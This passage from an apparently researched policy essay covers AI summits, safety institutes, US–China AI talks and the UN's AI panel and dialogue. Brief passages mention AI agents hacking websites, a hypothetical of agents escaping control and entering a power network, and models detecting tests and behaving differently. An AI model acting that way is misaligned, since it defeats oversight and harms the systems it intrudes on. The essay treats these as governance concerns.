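Published counts of the signatories differ. The copy of the statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. *The Paris AI Summit*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, gives 57 states, the Law Gazette gives 60 national governments, and Climate Action gives 61. Late signatures may explain the higher figures, since Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* describes 60 signatories "so far". That total matches the Canadian list if the two organisations are included.

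China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. The American government gave no formal reasons, but Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, many observers also suspected that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

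Britain objected for a different reason. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. If both governments meant what they said, France would have struggled to satisfy both, since Britain wanted more on security and governance and Vance wanted less regulation. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Paris list.

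The Paris Statement contains nothing on catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of control, and it omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. The signatories praised the first two summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". Their priorities were access to AI, avoiding concentrated markets, the future of work, and energy use. Some founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* noted.

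Tasioulas and his co-authors welcomed the Paris summit's move away from existential threats, but considered the summit a missed opportunity to agree on a shared direction for regulation.

The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) makes the legal form of the summit text clear by listing it for approval as an "NBI", EU shorthand for a non-binding instrument. All the member governments that voted were in favour. Voting ended on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so the hosts had settled the text before most guests arrived.

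### New Delhi, February 2026

India called the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit, and the United States and Britain endorsed its declaration. The list of endorsers published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. Russia and Ukraine are both on it, as are Iran and Israel.

Earlier reports gave lower numbers because the list stayed open. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February. India's IT minister said that 86 of them were countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

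Seven countries that signed in Paris are missing: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. The African Union Commission is also missing. Absence from an open list is weaker evidence of disagreement than the two refusals in Paris, because a government may not have acted yet.

The declaration is mainly about access and development. India organised it around seven themes, or "chakras", including skills, science, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources". The endorsers recognised that making AI more affordable is important, and they took note of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter on spreading access to it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. On safety, they agreed only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and they favoured technical solutions, suitable policies and "industry-led voluntary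 measures".

The summit texts moved away from risk. The word "risk" and its variants appear 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris Statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration, which also lacks the words "safety" and "frontier". The growth from 28 countries to 90 is therefore not evidence that more governments agree about catastrophic risk. Many of the newcomers, such as Bhutan, Fiji and the Gambia, have no frontier developers to regulate, and it is reasonable for them to want affordable access from a summit. The wording probably also made it easier for the United States to return, since it contains nothing that a government opposed to regulation would have to reject.

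### The scientific report

Two products of the early summits did keep their focus on what advanced models can do. The older is the International AI Safety Report. According to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament, Britain launched it at Bletchley Park as a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. It was meant to bring together international research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.

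An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit. Governments agreed at that summit to support future reports, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before New Delhi. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. It predates the UN's Scientific Panel by almost two years.

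### The network of institutes

The summits also produced a network of government bodies that test advanced AI. Britain set up the first AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In Seoul the ten leaders and the EU declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network", and the institutes launched it in November 2024. Its ten members, which do not include China or India, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

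In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government said the new name reflected the group's "evolving priorities" and stressed that public trust is vital to AI adoption. The new name dropped the word "safety", much as the summit titles had, but the network's members stayed the same.

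The members have also tested models together. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents. Joint tests are useful because two teams can reach different results on the same model. For example, a team that gives the model worse tools or less time than the other team does may wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability.

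The network completed its first guidance on this problem when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers how independent evaluators should define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, bring out a model's best performance and keep adequate logs, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute. To make results comparable, evaluators need to consider both the settings under which a model produces its answers and how they score those answers.

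Three members published papers on related questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to begin by asking which decision their results could change.

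### Does each host start again?

Critics object that every host resets the agenda and that nobody tracks what earlier guests promised. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, describes how AI safety specialists arrived in Paris expecting France to respect the process begun at Bletchley Park, even if its priorities differed. Instead they heard Vance say, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." The missing thresholds are a stronger example, because ministers had set themselves a deadline for proposing them. The joint statement from Paris contained no proposal, and the New Delhi declaration did not mention any previous summit.

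Defenders of the summits can reply that the scientific report and the network have continued beyond the meetings that created them. Both carried on under hosts with other interests and through a change of government in Washington. They probably lasted because someone has the job of running them between summits. Bengio leads the report, and the network's members have permanent institutes with their own staff. A host's organising team, by contrast, has little reason to stay together after the summit.

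The reply is convincing about sharing knowledge but much less so about keeping promises. Bengio's report covers the science and the institutes compare ways of testing models, but neither is responsible for checking whether governments did what they agreed to. The Seoul commitments call for companies to report publicly on their own progress, but no summit has created a body to review those reports.

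Switzerland, the next host, seems aware of the problem. It will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti said that Switzerland wants "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council said it also wants partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the event. It expects the summit to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and said that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

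The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity for all and the safe, responsible use of AI. That would bring safety back as one of two main subjects, although the plans published by August 2026 did not mention catastrophic risk or a review of earlier promises. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the European physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is coordinating the preparations. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a series of consultations, called Road to Geneva, through which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can influence the preparations. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, and Switzerland's president has said that the two countries will work together, Swissinfo reported. This gives the Swiss an opportunity to hand over a list of unfinished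 work.

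## The case for a direct US–China arrangement

The US and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all the companies that build frontier models. The strongest models are American and their closest rivals are Chinese, though a few developers, such as Mistral in France, are based elsewhere. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, calls the two countries the world's "two AI superpowers", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. If Washington and Beijing agreed on how to handle dangerous models, their rules could cover most of the danger.

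A wider agreement would achieve little without the United States and China. If a hundred other countries ratified a treaty limiting the training of dangerous models but these two stayed out, nearly all such training would continue. Each also has reason to fear that restraining its own companies would give the other the lead, and only the other can relieve that fear.

Some dangers arise between the United States and China themselves. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Talks also offer an intelligence benefit, as former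 American officials expect them to teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

The argument is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The US and Chinese governments can decide whether their companies may publish such a model, but they cannot control who uses it afterwards. The argument may also weaken with time. Trump puts the American lead over China at a year to eighteen months, and developers in other countries could eventually build models as dangerous as today's best.

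### Three meetings in 2026

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24 reported that Bessent spoke of a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

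Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York in September, during the eighth round of US–China trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models (观察者网, *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”*, 2026). Afterwards, he said the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline, and he named runaway agents and non-state actors among the main risks (信報, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

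Xi visited Washington a few days later, from 23 to 25 September. The presidents approved a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November, and a channel for AI incidents. Trump still refused to slow American development or share much with China. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But by 10 November, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). These positions are compatible if the United States shares its testing methods but not its models, although a good test for a dangerous ability can reveal how to produce that ability.

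The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump denounced "globalist regulation" of AI during the trip, but on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details or timetable. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

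It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government seems to have announced a result by early December. There is also no public sign that the incident channel works. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it or what each side would tell the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit later in December.

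### The legal standing of the Shenzhen understanding

Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then put the rule more narrowly, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

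A president's definite spoken promise can bind his country, so the lack of a written text does not rule out a binding commitment. But it is hard to show what Trump and Xi said and whether they intended to create a legal duty. Bessent was only reporting their conversation, and a US Treasury secretary's account is weak evidence of what China's president promised.

Comparing the two governments' accounts helps. For the September meeting, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China issued a release, described in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). For Shenzhen, the American account consists of remarks by Trump and Bessent, while China published a summary, which appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*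 (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (Washington) | Established, with the next exchange in November | Agreed, with the next round in November |
| Incident channel (Washington) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology (Washington) | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Joint guardrails (Shenzhen) | Trump: the presidents agreed to make some | Xi: the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks |
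| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Bessent: the presidents agreed | Xi: AI should always remain under human control; no mention of military use |

The Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting says the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship, but on AI it gives only Xi's view of what the two countries should do. It reports no agreement on military AI. The two leaders also issued a joint statement with President Putin of Russia on subjects including nuclear risks and UN reform, but AI is not among the topics listed in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

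Ihlen's promise to Denmark was much better documented than the Shenzhen understanding. No published account of the latter includes a request, a reply or the exact words, although the interpreters' notes may contain them. On the public evidence, the understanding is at most a political commitment, and perhaps only an American description of one. If software launched a major strike without human approval, the other government could complain of a broken promise but would struggle to prove a breach of international law on that ground alone. China could change this by confirming in its own words that the rule is a commitment, although a signed text would be better.

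The September outcomes are easier to prove, because the two governments published nearly matching accounts within a day of each other. Their disagreement over the name is minor, since both texts clearly concern the same technology. But they did not sign a common text, and a promise to exchange views is too vague to create much of a legal duty. The promise to set up a channel is more definite, and a lawyer could argue that it is binding, but without a deadline or a description of the channel, it would be hard to say when either side had broken it.

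According to the same Chinese release, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The governments planned a signed document for military crises but announced none for AI. Even that memorandum was still unfinished in November, and The Korea Times reported that progress was slow because American officials disagreed about it.

### The countries without a say

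The other 191 UN members are not part of these talks, so they cannot propose topics or block a text. This matters little for an incident channel, which imposes no obligations on them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the two countries to talk, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

Joint rules for models would affect other countries much more. To keep powerful models away from criminals, for example, the two governments might stop their companies from publishing open-weight models above a certain ability. A university in Nairobi or a hospital in Jakarta would then lose models it could have run without either government's permission. The Kenyan and Indonesian governments might accept that loss for the sake of safety, but they would have had no chance to argue for exceptions. Wider participation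 has some support even on the Chinese side. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for more countries' voices to be heard.

The two governments could also trade AI safety against other interests. Their first AI dialogue was part of talks that also covered tariffs, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). This link helps because the trade negotiators meet often and have direct access to their presidents, but a quarrel over rare earths could interrupt the AI talks as well. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that discussing disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere.

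### Checking compliance, and what a hotline can do without it

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and a technician could change that overnight.

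The governments would first have to define human involvement. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack, which could mean hundreds of separate decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The software would then choose the targets in practice, even if a person formally approved every strike.

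Crisis hotlines avoid much of this difficulty because using one does not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the link to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were heading towards the ship. That message was useful regardless of the link's legal status. The two governments had signed a memorandum on the link, but its practical value lay largely in an annex specifying the circuits and equipment.

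An AI channel could work in a similar way. Suppose agents from an American company escape its control and enter a Chinese power company's network:

1. Chinese engineers trace the traffic to American servers and suspect an attack.
2. An American official uses the channel to say that the company has lost control of its agents, and passes on the network addresses they are using and a way to block them.
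3. The Chinese engineers test that information. If the block works, they have some evidence that the message was honest, without having to trust the official.

The exchange would work only if officials had agreed beforehand who answers and what information they may share. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a habit of talking before a crisis. 玉渊谭天 adds that the mechanism cannot remain a spoken promise. The two sides need to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one fails to do so. They could write most of this into an operating manual without making a treaty.

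Experience with another US–China channel is less encouraging. In 1998 the two countries signed an agreement to hold talks on preventing accidents between their forces at sea and in the air. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The signed agreement did not keep the meetings going during a political crisis, so putting the AI channel in a treaty would not guarantee that someone answered it. A line between technical staff, separate from political meetings, might be more likely to survive a crisis.

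A hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, as Gilad Abiri points out in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He welcomes the incident channel but wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would be a start, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

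Allies have gone further in bilateral deals. In April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum under which their AI safety institutes planned to run joint tests and possibly exchange staff. Later that year the two institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Britain and Canada also agreed in 2024 that their institutes would work together. Such memoranda usually set out plans rather than legal duties, and the testing depends on developers granting access. The United States and China have announced no comparable arrangement for testing each other's unreleased models.

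## The case for a seat for every state: the United Nations

Any rules for AI models that the United States and China agree on will also affect people in countries that had no say in the rules. Supporters of the United Nations argue that people affected by AI should help write its rules, and that only the UN gives every state an equal seat.

When UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, he described the spread of AI as an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). In the same speech, he said most nations have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, argued in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) that AI governance cannot succeed if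 only the technologically strongest countries shape it. It called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for the task.

The Dialogue's co-chairs were Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, and Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's. Tammsaar argued for including everyone on the practical ground that governments make better-informed decisions when they hear more voices. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits. An AI-powered scam in East Africa, for example, might use a local language and mobile money accounts. Officials in Nairobi would probably think to test for that before officials in Washington.

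The argument from consent supports giving Kenya a say but does not settle how large a say. Each government has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A government may also ignore the citizens whom AI affects most. The Group of 77 nevertheless wants member states to remain central to the process. The European Union puts more weight on groups outside government. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, called their participation essential.

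Many governments also want a seat for reasons other than safety. The Group of 77 regards AI as "first and foremost, a development issue", a phrase that also appears in South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In Geneva the group asked for computing power, training, finance and technology transfer. These priorities are sensible for a country with no frontier developers and few data centres, but they differ from the safety concerns that brought governments to Bletchley Park.

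### From UNESCO to the General Assembly

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced the UN system's first global text on AI ethics. Its members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The text covers subjects including human rights, transparency and human oversight, and it opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Under UNESCO's constitution, members must submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and report on what they have done, but they need not follow the recommendation. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

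Khaled El-Enany, UNESCO's Director-General, told the Geneva meeting that a significant gap remains between ambition and implementation. UNESCO works with more than 80 countries to narrow the gap, for instance by strengthening their laws and institutions.

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American-led text on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. On 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese-led text on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. It adopted both without a vote, so neither power blocked the other's text. Both resolutions are recommendations to states.

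That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the UN's broader Pact for the Future. In it they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue. Negotiators took almost another year to settle how the two would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, and Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN remains relevant. The consensus ended within six months, when the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

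### What resolution 79/325 provides

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates apply through an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40, and the Assembly appoints them. Governments can nominate candidates but cannot send representatives. UN employees are ineligible, candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

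Under the limit on nationality, Americans and Chinese hold only four of the 40 seats, though by the Panel's own figures their two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. But the limit doesn't cover the country where members work, so American universities and companies can employ members of other nationalities, up to two at each institution.

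The Panel must write one report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. Its work should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it can tell governments that developers set their own danger thresholds and that no standard system exists for outsiders to verify them, but it should not tell governments to license developers. The UN General Assembly asked it to synthesise existing research and gave it no power to demand a company's data or to test a model itself.

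Governments are supposed to discuss the Panel's findings at the Global Dialogue, which meets for two days a year. The Dialogue's mandate lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source software. The first two echo the American and Chinese resolutions of 2024.

Military AI is outside the mandate of both bodies, so the Dialogue does not cover the Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in military operations or any other use of AI in war. This limit is awkward for frontier models, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. Guterres acknowledged in Geneva that civilian and military uses of AI are not clearly separate, but he still called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

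The resolution's verbs show which parts have legal effect. When the Assembly "establishes", "decides" or "requests" something, it is usually managing the UN's own affairs, but anyone it "encourages" to act can decline.

| What the Assembly did | Who must act | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Established the Panel and the Dialogue and fixed how they work | The UN | Binding within the UN |
| Required disclosure of conflicts of interest | Candidates for the Panel | A condition of nomination and appointment |
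| Requested an open call for candidates and staff support | The Secretary-General | An instruction, to carry out within existing resources |
| Decided that the second pair of co-chairs will seek "common understandings" | The co-chairs | A duty to consult governments, which remain free to disagree |
| Encouraged UN agencies to consider the work of the Panel and the Dialogue | Agencies such as UNESCO | None |
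| Encouraged voluntary contributions | Governments, companies and foundations | None |

No clause requires a developer to do anything. The private sector is mentioned by name only once, among the donors the Assembly encourages to contribute.

Those donors matter because the Assembly provided no new money. In the Panel's first report, the secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, and said the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. The resolution requires contributions to be made public, which lets outsiders see who is paying but does not protect the Panel if the donors lose interest.

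The Assembly may reconsider both the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Panel's scientists report to the Dialogue and serve until 2029, so the Assembly could end the Dialogue more than a year before their terms expire.

### The Panel's preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026. It elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

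The central problem in the preliminary report is an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Testing has not kept up. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. A model may also have memorised the answers to a public test, or detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

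The Panel's figures on concentration support the Group of 77's complaint. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of the total. The Panel concludes that these companies make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally, and that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them developing, take no part in major discussions on governing AI.

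The report is less informative about remedies. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, but found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. The Panel has started to publish thematic briefs, and one on this subject would be useful.

Much of the Panel's material on frontier risks will be familiar to readers of the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's experts, however, so a government that distrusts a British-founded project has less reason to dismiss their findings. According to the Panel's disclaimer, members broadly agree with the Panel's report but need not endorse every point. Ressa told the Geneva meeting that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence, and she called the result "the floor of our concern,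 not the ceiling".

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish the Panel's independence. The formal protections against government influence are fairly strong, since members have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. The Panel is less independent of the UN itself. A UN office coordinates its secretariat, and its report starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks on this scale. The Panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks among developers, governments and scientists. The wording is mild but close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the Panel.

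### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs' summary, cited in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

Other counts are higher. On the opening morning, a senior UN official spoke of more than 170 countries and more than 4,000 registrations. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part. Some of the higher figures may include people who registered but did not come. If the UN's lower figure is right, at least 30 member states did not attend.

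After the Panel presented its report, delegates discussed four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, chose the divide between countries as his theme, according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

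Guterres came closest to a proposal on frontier AI when he called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating them. He was more specific about children, asking companies to pledge to test any system a child can access for risks to children, with independent oversight, and to ensure that the system connects a child in distress to a person who can help. He also promised to give the Assembly recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. These were his own initiatives, and the Dialogue had no procedure for adopting them.

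The meeting also discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as smaller coalitions working on shared problems, with the UN connecting their efforts. For instance, some countries might pool computing resources while others agreed on a standard for marking AI-generated images. A coalition could make progress without waiting for all 193 governments, and others could adopt its results later. This resembles the G7's hope for the Hiroshima code, except that the coalitions would be linked to a forum in which every state has a seat.

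### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and that countries gain real capacity as well as access.
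2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be part of every stage of an AI system's life.
4. AI is too much for any one government, company or institution to govern, so they need to cooperate, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

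Hardly any government would object to these points. They do not mention frontier models, loss of control or biological weapons, although safe AI was one of the four themes and the Panel had warned of possible catastrophic outcomes days earlier. None of the four areas contains red lines, although civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include them, among them a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

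One reason may be that governments, unlike most other groups in the preparatory consultations, ranked building capacity above safety. Another is that the two co-chairs could record only what they thought nearly everyone accepted. They acknowledged in the summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) points out. Even these modest conclusions are not binding on any government.

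### What the next co-chairs have to deliver

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea.

Williams and Cha have a harder task than López and Tammsaar, who needed only each other's approval for their summary. Resolution 79/325 requires Williams and Cha to consult governments in order "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally, so they need governments to accept a text. That text will then feed into the September review of the Compact. The resolution does not specify the text's legal form, its length or how many governments must agree to it. If the Assembly later endorsed the text in a resolution, it would still be a recommendation to states, but it would have far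 more political weight than the 2026 summary.

Costa Rica has proposed one possible subject, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House suggests could include shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in several languages. If one country's regulator records an AI incident only when somebody is harmed, while its neighbour's also records near misses, their totals cannot be compared, and a company operating in both countries needs two sets of records. A common definition would solve both problems without requiring either country to change what it permits.

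The co-chairs will work under a new Secretary-General, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. The Assembly created the Dialogue, so his successor cannot abolish it but could give it less attention and fewer staff.

### Whether talk can lead to rules

Critics can fairly call the Dialogue a talking shop. Even Chatham House, which wants the UN's work to continue, accepts that this work cannot bind the United States or China. Tanner and colleagues report that at a meeting of AI policy experts in July, some participants called the Geneva discussion abstract and found the way forward unclear. Others considered the discussion the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to influence AI governance. The Group of 77 judges success by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology, rather than by how many meetings take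 place.

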